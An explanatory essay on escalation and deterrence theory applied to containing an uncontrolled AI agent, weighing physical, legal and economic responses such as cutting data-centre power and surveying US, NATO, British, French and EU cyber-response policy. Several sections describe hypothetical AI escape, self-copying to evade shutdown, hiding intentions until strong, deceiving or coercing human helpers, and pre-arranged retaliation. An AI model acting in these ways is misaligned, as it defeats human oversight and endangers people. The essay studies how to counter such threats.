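# Answering a digital attack by physical, legal or economic means: horizontal and cross-domain escalation against an AI adversary

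## What it means to answer an attack in another domain

Cross-domain escalation is the practice of answering an act in one setting, or by one kind of means, with an act in another, as when a government responds to a cyberattack with trade sanctions or an air strike. Strategists developed the idea for conflicts between states, and several governments say they may answer a serious cyberattack outside cyberspace. The idea is also relevant to an uncontrolled AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any person, company or state. If such an AI is breaking into computers and is better at this than the people trying to keep it out, more of the same effort will not help them much. They might be able to respond where the AI is weaker, for example by cutting off its electricity, freezing the money it spends or prosecuting the people who help it.

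Whether an AI agent has such a weakness depends on how it runs. The agent is built around a model, a large file of numbers from which a computer calculates text or other output. Ordinary software gives the model information, carries out the commands it produces (such as running a program or sending a message) and feeds the results back in. Repeating this loop lets the agent work on a task for a long time without a person. Anyone with access to the model and software files can copy them to another machine, including the agent itself if it has that access. But a copy does nothing until it runs on hardware. The most capable models need specialised chips, usually many of them together in a data centre. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. The agent also needs a network connection to reach anyone else's computers. Cutting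 the power stops that copy, but the files remain on the disk, and a second copy in another country carries on as before.

### Upwards, outwards and across

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant line. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), written for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gives a similar definition. More violence is not escalation unless at least one side sees it as crossing such a line. In the Second World War, the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had ruined Japan's economy, but no single step changed the terms of the war. The atomic bomb on Hiroshima did less damage than the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, yet leaders on both sides saw it as the start of something new.

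The two sides can also disagree about where the lines are. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before and regarded them as a major escalation. An act counts as escalation if even one side thinks it crosses a line. Bombing a data centre to stop an AI would still count as escalation even if the AI recognised no lines, because the country where the data centre stands would almost certainly think one had been crossed.

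Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict where the parties are already fighting it. Germany did this in the First World War when it brought poison gas to the Western Front. Horizontal escalation widens a conflict to new places, targets or participants, as when Iraq, under air attack by an American-led coalition in 1991, fired ballistic missiles at Israel. (It did Iraq no good. Israel stayed out of the war.)

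*Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016), a study of crises between states, describes a clear case of cross-domain escalation. In July 2014, forces allied with the separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down a Malaysian airliner, probably by mistake, killing all 298 people on board. Two weeks later, the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian finance, energy and defence because it suspected Russia of supplying the weapon. Within another week, Russia banned most food imports from the EU. A military incident had led to a trade dispute through deliberate steps by both the EU and Russia.

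Writers on strategy disagree about what "horizontal" escalation covers. RAND's analysts use the term only for geographic spread and treat changes in a side's aims or rules of conduct as a third category, "political" escalation. Sweijs and colleagues use it for any widening in place, time or kind of instrument, so the first trade restriction in a crisis is horizontal escalation and each harsher one after it is vertical. In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Mallory says a conflict spreads "horizontally" when it draws in new regions, countries or groups, and "laterally" when it enters a new domain. Mallory's distinction is the most useful one for a contest with an AI, although "cross-domain" is a more common term than "lateral". Here, horizontal escalation is widening a conflict to new places, targets or participants, and cross-domain escalation is responding by a different kind of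 means, though one act can be both.

RAND's analysts doubt that such labels explain much. A naval blockade of an enemy's homeland during a small regional war could be vertical, horizontal and political escalation all at once, and knowing this would not help anyone decide whether to order it. Their doubt seems right for two armies with roughly the same strengths, but less clearly so when one side is far better than the other at one thing. Defenders who chase an AI from servers in one country to servers in the next have escalated horizontally, but they are still in a hacking contest that they lose. Getting the servers' electricity cut off would at least move the conflict outside hacking.

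A domain here means any setting or kind of means in which a contest takes place, including law and the economy. This is broader than the American military's list of five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. That list leaves out courts and banks, which matter when the opponent is software that has to rent its computers. Manzo (2011) calls "cross-domain" an ambiguous term, because actions can be sorted by the platform they come from or by the effects they have. A cyberattack that stops a power station starts in cyberspace and does its damage on land. ISSI's *Cross-Domain Deterrence in the Age of AI and Cyber Weapons*, an issue brief from a Pakistani institute, gives the example of a single cyberattack that blinds satellites. If actions are sorted by their effects, an AI could therefore be the first to leave the digital domain, and people who then sent engineers to disconnect its servers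 could fairly say that they were not the first to cross over.

### Deterring an attacker and disabling it

People might respond to an attack in another domain either to give the attacker a reason to stop or to make it unable to continue.

Deterrence belongs to the first of these. It prevents an act by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain (deterrence by punishment) or by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial). A little algebra shows how the two work. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds and *p* the chance that it does. Let *k* be the cost of making the attempt, *C* the cost of the punishment that the defender threatens, and *q* the chance that the defender carries out the threat. All of these are the attacker's own estimates. An attacker that weighs costs and gains will hold back when

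*qC* + *k* > *pG*.

Punishment works on the left side. The defender threatens something worse (a larger *C*) or makes the threat more believable (a larger *q*), and may well use another domain to do both. Denial works on the right side by lowering *p* through better-protected networks, backups and fewer ways in. It deters less well when an attempt takes so little effort that *k* is close to zero, as may be true of software that can repeat an attack a million times. Even a very small chance of success is then worth another try. The defenses may still stop the attacks, but they haven't deterred the attacker.

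The inequality does not apply to disabling an attacker, which means taking away what it needs to act, whether or not it responds to threats. Strategists have long distinguished disabling from threatening, under other names. Mallory separates coercion, which uses threats to influence an opponent's choices, from control, which uses political, economic or military force to restrict the choices available to it. Coercion fails unless the opponent is able to compromise. Control starts from a judgement about the opponent's strategy, but that judgement matters less as the opponent's options run out. Mallory places deterrence by denial between the two, closer to control, and prefers it to punishment wherever it is feasible, because punishment requires continued coercion.

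The same physical act can be used to threaten an AI or to disable it. Suppose the authorities can switch off a data centre in which an uncontrolled AI is running. A threat to do so works only if the AI learns of it, believes it, minds being switched off, and can avoid it by behaving differently. Switching the data centre off requires none of this, but it disables the AI only if the authorities have the right building and there are no other copies. The threat therefore depends on the AI's aims and the shutdown on its location, and people could easily know a good deal about one and almost nothing about the other.

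The two plans can also conflict. Mallory observes that an aggressor with nothing left to lose is hard to influence. Defenders who have shut down nine of an AI's ten data centres may have little left to threaten it with, so they would need to be able to shut down the tenth.

Escalation dominance is the ability to raise a conflict to a level where one side has an advantage that the opponent cannot offset by escalating further or elsewhere. People would have it over an AI if they could shut down its machines and it had no damaging way left to respond. That condition is hard to meet, and RAND's analysts regard escalation dominance as more of an aspiration than a feasible goal even between states.

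### Kahn's ladder

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND. Kahn described a typical escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" (reprinted by the Hudson Institute). Either side could usually win by increasing its efforts, if the other did not offset this by increasing its own. Kahn therefore thought that each side is held back mostly by fear of how the other will react, and less by the effort or expense of the step itself. The same reasoning applies directly to an AI opponent. Cutting the power to a building takes little effort, but it is unclear what the AI could do in return, and to whom.

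Kahn arranged the possible steps of a confrontation between nuclear powers as a ladder with 44 rungs. According to the magazine Prospect, the ladder starts with diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations and reaches "Large Conventional War" at rung 12 and "Barely Nuclear War" at rung 15. The rungs above that are almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons. Five years earlier, Kahn had written about escalation as though nobody would be able to control it, but since then the superpowers had managed the Cuban missile crisis step by step. Kahn meant the ladder to show that there are many paths between a small crisis and an all-out war, and that none of them is inevitable because a side could stop on a rung or climb down. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, Kahn also introduced the term "escalation dominance" in this setting. Kahn applied it to a "given region" of the ladder,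 so a side could dominate at one level but not at another.

Kahn's escalation ladder has had critics from the start. A 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson complained that Kahn left out who is fighting whom, where and why, and so lost touch with conflict as it usually happens. RAND's analysts make two more specific complaints. First, a ladder ranks its rungs, but there may be no ranking of dissimilar measures that both sides would accept. They might disagree, for example, about whether killing a nation's leader is more provocative than gravely insulting its religion. Cross-domain moves constantly raise this problem. The two sides could also disagree about whether freezing a computing company's accounts is a bigger step than cutting the power to one of its buildings. Second, climbing a ladder takes effort, while escalation can happen by accident. The analysts prefer to compare escalation to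 crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcomes at the bottom.

The most relevant objection to Kahn's ladder here came from Kevin Tebbit, a former head of the British defence ministry's civil service. He told Prospect that it assumes the opponent broadly shares your own rationality, and if not, "then you were in trouble". Kahn saw the problem and drew up a separate, hypothetical Soviet ladder, which looked worryingly different from the American one. Nobody has much idea whether an AI would have a ladder, or what it would look like.

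### How cross-domain deterrence got its name

The escalation ladder was a product of nuclear weapons. Cross-domain deterrence, the use of threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another type, became a separate subject because of satellites and computer networks. Gartzke and Lindsay, in *Cross-Domain Deterrence*, trace the concept to the last part of the George W. Bush administration, when American officials and commanders faced new threats to military systems in space and cyberspace. In 2007 China destroyed a satellite with a missile, and attackers in Russia flooded Estonian websites with traffic. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, an earlier chapter by the same scholars (Lindsay and Gartzke 2016), dates the term slightly later, to around the time Barack Obama took office, and places its origin at the US command responsible for nuclear weapons. The dates probably differ because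 officials were worried about the problem before they had a name for it.

In 2010 the Pentagon gathered scholars and industry experts, gave them classified briefings and asked them what to do. Lindsay and Gartzke report that the discussion raised more questions than it answered. Participants asked how to deter an attack that has "no return address" and how to credibly threaten military retaliation for cyberattacks that might be mere nuisances. Nobody had a record of how states use these new capabilities, and there were no shared norms about what is proportionate, so a move that one side meant to be calming might provoke the other into striking first. These difficulties all arose with human opponents, whose motives the experts had at least some practice in guessing.

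The practice is much older than the name. Sparta used its army to try to deter Athens, which relied on its navy to deter Sparta. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain, so Germany first tried to defeat the Royal Air Force to expose the ships. When this failed, it turned to submarines, which had some success until the Allies learned to hunt them. Lindsay and Gartzke compare this to rock, paper, scissors and conclude that a challenger blocked in one domain has an incentive to work around the barrier in another. People who cut an AI off from its data centre would have to expect it to do the same. It might look for other computers, or for people it could pay or persuade to provide them.

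## Judging whether a change of domain would help

Before moving a conflict into a domain where an AI is weak, its opponents need some idea of what the AI could do next and how much damage they would do to themselves. If they cut the power to the AI's data centre and it carries on from another one, they have lost the use of a data centre while doing the AI very little harm, and they may have provoked something worse.

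### What escalation dominance requires

The best position in any conflict would be the ability to win at every level of intensity and to choose the level. Escalation dominance requires less. According to RAND's analysts, the opponent may still have ways to escalate, as long as none of them would improve its position. People facing an uncontrolled AI would need an advantage in the new domain that the AI cannot offset, and they would need to be able to bear their own losses.

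The advantage is probably the easiest of these to get. An electricity company can send someone to disconnect a building, and hacking can't reconnect the cable. But even very weak opponents usually find some way to escalate. RAND's analysts mention fighters who turn to irregular warfare or use their own citizens as human shields. They also point out that American reluctance to kill large numbers of civilians gives insurgents an advantage that doesn't depend on weapons. An AI could get the same protection by accident if it runs on machines that also hold a hospital's records, because cutting the power would make the records unavailable too.

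NATO came close to escalation dominance during its 1999 air campaign against Serbia. The Serbs hoped that their air defences, NATO's bombing errors or help from abroad would weaken the alliance's resolve, but these hopes failed one after another. RAND's analysts add that the label "escalation dominance" does not explain what happened, because anyone who knows enough to apply it already knows everything they could learn from it.

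In *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance* (2017), the American defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons gives five reasons why the United States should not seek such dominance. Some concern only great powers, such as the shrinking American lead over China and Russia in conventional forces, but others apply more widely. Greater capabilities may not decide a contest if the opponent has more at stake. A side that thinks it is dominant may underestimate its opponent's resolve, and the weaker side may take larger risks when it sees a brief opportunity. An AI that expects to lose its machines within hours could be in that position if keeping them matters to its goals.

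Fitzsimmons also observes that superiority does not deter anyone who fails to recognise it. This matters when threatening an AI but not when disabling it, because people who intend to shut it down would do better if it underestimated them.

Fitzsimmons recommends that states seek specific advantages and give up on dominance. Defenders would then ask whether a particular move is worth making, a narrower question that they can express as a calculation.

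### Weighing a single move

Let *L* be the loss that the defenders expect if the contest stays digital, and *R* the loss that remains if the move works. Let *p* be the chance that it works and *C* the harm that it does to the defenders whether it works or not. Finally, let *q* be the chance that the opponent makes a counter-move and *E* what that would cost. If the defenders stay where they are, they expect to lose *L*. If they move, they expect to lose *pR* + (1 − *p*)*L* + *C* + *qE*. Moving is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

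*p*(*L* − *R*) > *C* + *qE*.

The left side is the loss the defenders can expect to avoid, and the right side is what they can expect to lose by avoiding it. Suppose *L* is 100, *R* is 20 and *E* is 100, in any unit. The table compares four situations, and all its numbers, including these, are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *C* | *q* | *p*(*L* − *R*) | *C* + *qE* | Move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
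| A counter-move is unlikely | 0.6 | 15 | 0.2 | 48 | 35 | Yes |
| A counter-move is likelier | 0.6 | 15 | 0.35 | 48 | 50 | No |
| As in the first row, but after a delay | 0.4 | 15 | 0.2 | 32 | 35 | No |
| A harsher move | 0.9 | 30 | 0.5 | 72 | 80 | No |

With *p* at 0.6 and *C* at 15, the answer changes when *q* passes 0.33. Nobody is likely to know the chance of a counter-move that precisely, so sensible people with the same evidence could disagree about whether to act. The third row shows that if the AI uses a delay to copy itself to other places, the move becomes less likely to work and stops being worth making, even though *C* hasn't changed. In the last row, the defenders choose a move that is much more likely to succeed, but it comes out worse than the milder one because it does them more harm and provokes more retaliation.

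It also matters whether the move is a punishment or an attempt to disable. An opponent that suffers a punishment can still hit back afterwards. If people disable an AI completely, it can't, so a counter-move becomes likely mainly when the attempt fails. Suppose that an AI which survives the attempt has an even chance of retaliating. With *p* at 0.6, the overall chance of retaliation is 0.4 × 0.5, which gives the 0.2 of the first row. (An AI could arrange in advance for something to happen after its shutdown, and then success would be no protection.)

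The sum is crude because it puts deaths, money and lost services into one unit and treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a large chance of a modest one. Many people would reject that equivalence if the enormous loss were a national blackout. The sum still shows what people disagree about, including what American planners disagreed about when they faced this kind of choice against the Soviet Union.

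### Striking the Soviet Union somewhere else

After the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter's advisers began to worry about a Soviet attack in the Persian Gulf. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) describes a top-secret 1980 study in which Pentagon staff considered ten ways of answering such an attack somewhere else, including striking Cuba, blockading shipping and supporting insurgents in countries allied with Moscow. To be worth doing, a move had to make Soviet leaders expect the invasion to do them more harm, gain the United States something to bargain with, or draw Soviet forces away from Iran.

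The staff could not agree on horizontal escalation. Some assumed that the United States could not defend Iran directly, and they thought horizontal escalation a risky but acceptable alternative to giving up the country or using nuclear weapons. Others saw it as an addition to a direct defence and were more doubtful. Both groups were considering the same moves, but they assumed a different *L* in the rule. People who think they are certain to lose a digital contest with an AI will accept physical measures that people with working defences would refuse.

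Walter Slocombe, a senior policy official, argued that the feasible moves, such as striking Cuba, "aren't significant enough" to affect what the Soviet Union did in Iran, and that more significant moves, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, were not feasible enough to rely on.

The Reagan administration took up the idea with more enthusiasm than Carter's had. In 1982 the Defense Department told Congress that the prospect of American forces carrying a war "to other arenas" was part of the most effective deterrent to Soviet aggression. Officials talked of being able to hit back in Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or Soviet Asia. The idea had most influence on the navy, which could attack Soviet targets from the sea wherever a war began. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the navy planned to press on the Soviet Union's maritime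 flanks, explicitly including its missile submarines among the targets, to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a global war. Those submarines carried nuclear weapons, which made the threat strong but also obviously dangerous.

Even this administration had reservations about widening a war. The White House's *U.S. National Security Strategy* (1982), a secret directive from that May, calls for American forces in a global war to counterattack wherever they can affect the outcome. But it adds that counteroffensives are "not a substitute" for being strong enough at the point under threat. It also says that limiting the scope of any war with the Soviet Union is in America's interest. An equivalent warning about AI would be that being able to cut the power is no reason to neglect network security.

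Joshua Epstein, a defence scholar, published the best-known criticism, "Horizontal Escalation: Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme", in *International Security* in the winter of 1983–84. *Naval Strategy and National Security*, a collection of articles from the journal, reprints it among the arguments for and against the administration's naval strategy. As Fitzsimmons summarises it, Epstein identified four things that a strike elsewhere might achieve. It could punish the Soviet Union, take something hostage to use in negotiating a settlement, gain territory to make up for what had been lost, or distract Soviet forces and leaders.

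Epstein's main objection was that the pressure depended on how much Soviet leaders valued the target. The easiest targets to hit were probably worth little to them, and hitting the most valuable ones carried the greatest risk of further escalation. To choose well, American planners would have to know how much the Kremlin valued each target, which was uncertain in peacetime and would change during a war. The operations would also use up forces needed for the main battle. Epstein concluded that the strategy was neither clear nor credible.

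The occasion to try the idea never came. Officials stopped mentioning it after Reagan's first few years, though they never publicly rejected it, and by the end of the decade events had made it obsolete. The episode is therefore good evidence of how careful people argued about such moves, but not of whether one would have worked.

We can learn more about outcomes from older wars. *Second-Area Operations* (Perry, Lorell and Lewis, 1984), a study for the Pentagon, looked at campaigns away from the main front of a war. The Allied attack on the Dardanelles in 1915 failed because the defenders exploited flaws in its planning and execution. Britain's early victories over the Italians in Africa in the Second World War carried little risk, because Italy had left itself exposed. Perry and colleagues doubted that a country could win a major war through such operations, but were sure that it could lose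 a great deal if the operations failed.

Their most interesting example is the American bombing raid on Tokyo in 1942. Unless something went badly wrong, the Americans would lose no more than a handful of aircraft and their crews, and they expected little beyond a lift in morale. But Japan's leaders reacted by extending the perimeter they meant to defend as far as Hawaii. They tried to take Midway and lost four aircraft carriers. The raid's enormous benefit to the Americans came from this reaction and had little to do with the bombs. Perry and colleagues emphasize how little the Americans put at risk, because it is easier to calculate and limit one's own losses than to predict the gains. Cutting power to one building for one day would similarly keep *C* small, although it would not limit *E*.

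### The Baltic test

In his 2019 article, Fitzsimmons used a hypothetical Russian seizure of territory in a Baltic state to ask whether the old criticisms still held. Russia could bring superior forces to the area quickly, so NATO would have the defender's usual reason for responding elsewhere. He judged four possible responses by their value, their risk of further escalation and how much they would set back other priorities. These criteria correspond roughly to the two sides of the rule.

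Striking the Russian forces then in Syria would have been easy and fairly safe, but Moscow had too little at stake there to give up a major gamble in the Baltic. A naval blockade looked more promising because Russia sent more than 80 per cent of its oil exports by ship and got over a third of its federal revenue from oil and gas. But a blockade would have taken time to hurt, and Russia could have used that time to dig in. Russia also produced most of its own energy and could trade overland with China.

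Attacking bases in Russia's Far East would have hurt Russia more, but it could have looked like the start of an attack on Russian nuclear forces. It would also have used up cruise missiles that NATO needed in Europe and the United States needed to deter China. Seizing Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, was the only one of the four options with a good chance of making Moscow reconsider, but it was also the most likely to provoke a nuclear response. It would have been about as hard as the counterattack in the Baltic that it was meant to avoid.

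Like Epstein, Fitzsimmons found that a move's value and risk tend to rise together. He added that leaders who had decided to invade a NATO country would already have allowed for losses in Syria or the Far East, so those losses would hardly surprise them. But he was less dismissive of such moves than Epstein. Before a war, Moscow could not be sure that NATO would reject them, and that doubt might help to deter it. During a war, making one could show that NATO was willing to accept serious costs. Fitzsimmons also insisted that the risk of a strike elsewhere be compared with the risk of a direct counterattack, not with doing nothing. For an AI adversary, this means that *L* has to include whatever might go wrong if people keep fighting it with software.

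All of this concerns military force in new places. Fitzsimmons left out cyber operations and financial measures because they did not fit the framework, and most of the argument is about changing a government's mind. Epstein's point about valuations matters much less when the aim is to shut off a machine, because the defenders need to know what the AI runs on rather than what it values. Its electricity and chips are easier to investigate than the Kremlin's wartime priorities.

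Slocombe's complaint carries over to an AI adversary much better. A government could easily have one rented server switched off, but this might achieve nothing. Switching off every large data centre in the country might stop the AI, but it would do immense harm to the government's own population, and hardly any government would do it. Any useful moves lie in between. An AI that can plan might also have allowed for losing a data centre and put copies elsewhere, much as Moscow would have allowed for losing some ships in the Pacific.

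### Does strength at hacking carry over?

How large *p* and *q* are depends on what a very capable AI could do outside computers, and people disagree about this.

One view is that skill at hacking need not bring physical power. Someone who breaks into a computer controls only what that computer controls, though that may be a lot. A program can open a networked circuit breaker, but it can't replace a burnt-out transformer, carry diesel to a generator or keep an engineer out of a building. Being a thousand times better at finding software flaws would not help with any of these. If that is right, a well-chosen physical move has a high chance of working, and the AI has few ways to answer it except more hacking, which it was presumably doing already.

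In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom challenged this kind of confidence. He argued that a weak AI would have a reason to behave well, because people could still stop it, and that it would act against them only once it was strong enough to succeed. People might therefore have a decisive physical advantage for years and see no reason to use it, and by the time a reason appeared, the advantage would be gone. Bostrom also doubted that an AI would need a body. In one scenario, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI orders custom-made DNA from laboratories by email and gets an unsuspecting person to mix the contents of the vials, as the first step towards building machines of its own.

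That scenario requires extraordinary scientific ability. In the essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, tried to describe one that requires only that AIs be about as capable as people and very numerous. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money and recruit human allies by persuasion, deception, threats or honest promises. The allies could then rent servers and buy property where the AIs could work in safety. Because humans would own the property on paper, the authorities might never notice that there was anything to shut down.

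Physical conditions at the end of 2026 partly support the first view. People still make the chips, build the data centres, replace the parts that fail and keep the power stations running. Robots do a lot of work in factories and warehouses, but people install and repair them and arrange the surroundings to suit them. An AI that lost all human help would sooner or later lose its hardware too. It is therefore hard to believe that an AI today could ignore the physical world, or would gain by getting rid of everyone.

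It is weaker evidence against Karnofsky, because in his argument the AIs work through people. An AI doesn't need a robot to recruit helpers remotely. The US Justice Department has prosecuted Americans who kept laptops running at home so that North Korean programmers abroad could pass as employees living in the United States. An AI with money and a plausible story could presumably make similar arrangements, and its helpers might not know they were working for an AI.

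An AI's dependence on human labour gives people power over it only if they can tell which labour it depends on. A technician who replaces a broken disk in a data centre usually doesn't know what the customer is running. People depend on the same data centres for payments, hospitals and much of their work, so withdrawing labour from every data centre would hurt people long before it stopped every copy of the AI.

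The two views may be right about the same AI at different times. An AI that has just escaped and is running on a few rented machines has no allies and nowhere safe to go, so cutting the power has a good chance of working. After some months of earning money and recruiting people, it might be much harder to stop. This is a reason to act early, but the expected loss *L* may also look small then, and a government would have to justify shutting down a data centre because of an AI that had so far done little harm.

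## Announcing that a cyberattack may be answered by other means

A government that waits to work out its response until an uncontrolled AI has done serious harm may well act too late. It can settle part of the question beforehand through declaratory policy, which is what it says publicly about how it may respond to an attack. With such a statement, a government usually wants attackers to expect a response, allies to expect help, and officials at home to know what their leaders are prepared to consider.

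A declaration can change the attacker's estimates of two terms in the condition for deterrence, *qC* + *k* > *pG*: the severity of the punishment (*C*) and the chance that the defender carries it out (*q*). Announcing that a cyberattack may lead to sanctions or air strikes raises *C*, because bombing an attacker is worse than almost anything a government can do to the attacker's computers. But it may lower *q*, since the attacker could reasonably doubt that anyone would start a war over a computer break-in.

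### A clear threshold or a vague one

A government also has to decide how much to reveal about its threshold, the level of harm above which it says or shows that it will respond more forcefully. If it names a precise level, attackers know how much harm they can do without provoking that response, but they may decide it is bluffing if it stays vague.

An example with invented numbers shows when each choice works better. Suppose an attacker can do any amount of harm up to 80, gains as much as the harm it does, and would lose 100 if punished. The government could announce a threshold of 50. Or it could promise to respond to "serious" attacks, which the attacker takes to mean a threshold anywhere between 20 and 80, with every level equally likely. The table shows how much harm the attacker would choose to do.

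| Attacker's belief that the government would act | Threshold announced at 50 | Threshold somewhere from 20 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Just under 50 | 20 |
| Even chance | Just under 50 | 80 |

With the vague threshold, each unit of harm above 20 gains the attacker 1 and adds one sixtieth to the chance that it has crossed the line. If the attacker is certain that the government would then act, each unit also brings an expected loss of about 1.7, so it stops at 20. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the government would act, the expected loss falls to about 0.8, and it goes up to 80. A vague threshold therefore protects better than a precise one against an attacker that believes the government will act, but worse against one that doubts it.

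In December 2015, more than a year after the legal deadline, the Pentagon sent Congress a report on deterring cyberattacks. The Obama administration wanted to remain "ambiguous on thresholds for response and consequences" to discourage attacks just below the threshold, according to Castelli (2015), in *Analyst criticizes Obama administration's cyber deterrence report*. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Castelli that ambiguity "probably hurts more than it helps", because it confuses opponents or they see it as bluffing. Lewis thought America's main problem was convincing others that its threats were credible, which is the situation in the table's second row.

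The administration did name the attacks that worried it most. Nextgov's *White House sends cyber deterrence policy to Congress* (2015) lists attacks meant to cause casualties, disrupt critical infrastructure such as the power grid, interfere with the command of American forces or steal intellectual property. But officials called the list "neither exhaustive nor static", and it includes both killing people and stealing trade secrets, so an attacker would learn little from it about the threshold. The possible responses were just as varied. Federal News Network mentions law enforcement, sanctions, cyber operations and military force.

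### American statements from 2011 to 2026

The 2015 report built on a promise the Obama administration had made in May 2011, in the White House's *International Strategy for Cyberspace*. The administration said it would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace "when warranted", as it would to any other threat, and reserved the right to use "all necessary means", which it listed as diplomatic, informational, military and economic. It gave no more precise threshold for responding, though it noted that some hostile acts could oblige it to act under its military alliances. It was more specific about restraint, promising to exhaust other options before using military force whenever it could, weigh the risks of acting against those of doing nothing, and seek broad international support.

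The first Trump administration added nuclear weapons to the range of possible responses, at least on paper. In the Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, the Pentagon said that the United States would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The definition depends on the target of an attack and does not specify the kind of weapon used. A cyberattack that brought down a national power grid could therefore qualify, though the Pentagon did not promise a nuclear response to one. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the phrase about non-nuclear strategic attacks and referred instead to a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic consequences.

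Under Donald Trump's second administration, the White House published a much shorter cyber strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, on 6 March 2026. The strategy promises to "disable cyber threats to America" and adds, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." It lists sanctions, the pursuit of hackers and spies, the dismantling of networks and "all instruments of national power", but gives no threshold for using them. It also boasts of cyber operators' part in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, presumably to suggest what might follow.

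Experts disagree about how new this is. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), a collection of reactions published by a British defence institute, Lewis calls the emphasis on disrupting adversaries before they can act a "major departure". Erica Lonergan, in the same collection, sees continuity with a move towards offence that began in 2018, when the Pentagon adopted "defend forward" and "persistent engagement", its terms for confronting opponents continually and close to the source of their attacks. The Biden administration kept both ideas and promised to use every instrument of national power. Lonergan does think the plan to give private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks is new.

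The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, supports parts of both views. Each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy, but the posture towards adversaries seems more aggressive. Officials had promised an action plan but apparently did not release one with the strategy.

Lonergan's view fits the documents better on responses outside cyberspace. The Obama administration had already reserved the right to respond by economic and military means in 2011, and Trump promised in a White House statement about his first-term cyber strategy to use "all available means". The larger change is that the 2026 text omits the earlier promise to try other options before force, and any mention of international law.

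Lonergan also noticed that the strategy mixes two aims, deterring opponents and disabling them. The heading "Shape Adversary Behavior" suggests threats that change an opponent's mind, but much of the text under it is about detecting and defeating opponents, whatever they think. Against an AI, disabling may be the more useful aim.

### NATO and the Europeans

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, its main promise, allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* describes the treaty's purpose as a joint pledge to help any member that is attacked. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, the allies agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5. They set no threshold and left the decision to the North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, "on a case-by-case basis". According to ITPro's *NATO adds cyber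 threats to collective response list*, the alliance then lacked the capacity to respond to a large cyberattack. This probably made the threat less credible.

An attacker could still hope to avoid retaliation by keeping each attack small. In Brussels in June 2021, the NATO allies addressed this by agreeing that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. They also agreed that their response need not stay within the cyber domain. They did not specify how many attacks would be enough, or over what period. Even if they invoked Article 5, each ally would take "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force.

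Britain has been clearer about what kind of harm would justify such a response. In a 2018 speech, the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that a cyber operation would give rise to a right of self-defence if it caused, or imminently threatened, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. His examples were a hostile state interfering with a nuclear reactor, causing widespread loss of life, and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crashed. He added that Britain could respond to a cyber intrusion by non-cyber means. Britain normally promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in its 2021 review of defence and foreign policy, the government reserved the right to reconsider this promise if emerging technologies came to threaten harm comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons.

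In a 2019 paper on international law in cyberspace, France's armed forces ministry said that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack if it caused substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage. Paralysing whole parts of the country's activity might be enough. The ministry also said that smaller attacks could together count as an armed attack if they came from the same source or from sources acting in concert. NATO adopted a similar position two years later. France's possible responses range from diplomatic protest to military force.

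The European Union, which has no army of its own, relies on diplomacy and sanctions. Its governments agreed on a "cyber diplomacy toolbox" in 2017 and added a sanctions regime in 2019 for attacks from outside the EU that have, or could have, a "significant effect". They judge that effect by factors such as the scale of the disruption, the number of people and countries affected, the money lost and the data stolen. They can then freeze the assets of those responsible and ban them from travelling to the EU. This threshold is much lower than the British or French ones, which is appropriate because the response is much milder.

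The main statements compare as follows.

| Statement | Threshold | Means named | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | "When warranted" | Diplomatic, informational, military, economic | Which acts warrant which response |
| United States, 2018 (nuclear) | "Extreme circumstances" | Nuclear weapons | Whether a cyberattack alone would qualify |
| NATO, 2014 and 2021 | An armed attack, possibly a cumulative one | Whatever each ally thinks necessary | When the Council would decide that this had happened |
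| Britain, 2018 | Death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack | Self-defence, including by non-cyber means | Which response to choose |
| France, 2019 | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage | Diplomacy to armed force | How much economic damage |
| European Union, 2017 and 2019 | A "significant effect", actual or potential | Diplomacy, asset freezes, travel bans | How to weigh the different effects |
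| United States, 2026 | None | All instruments of national power | Nearly everything |

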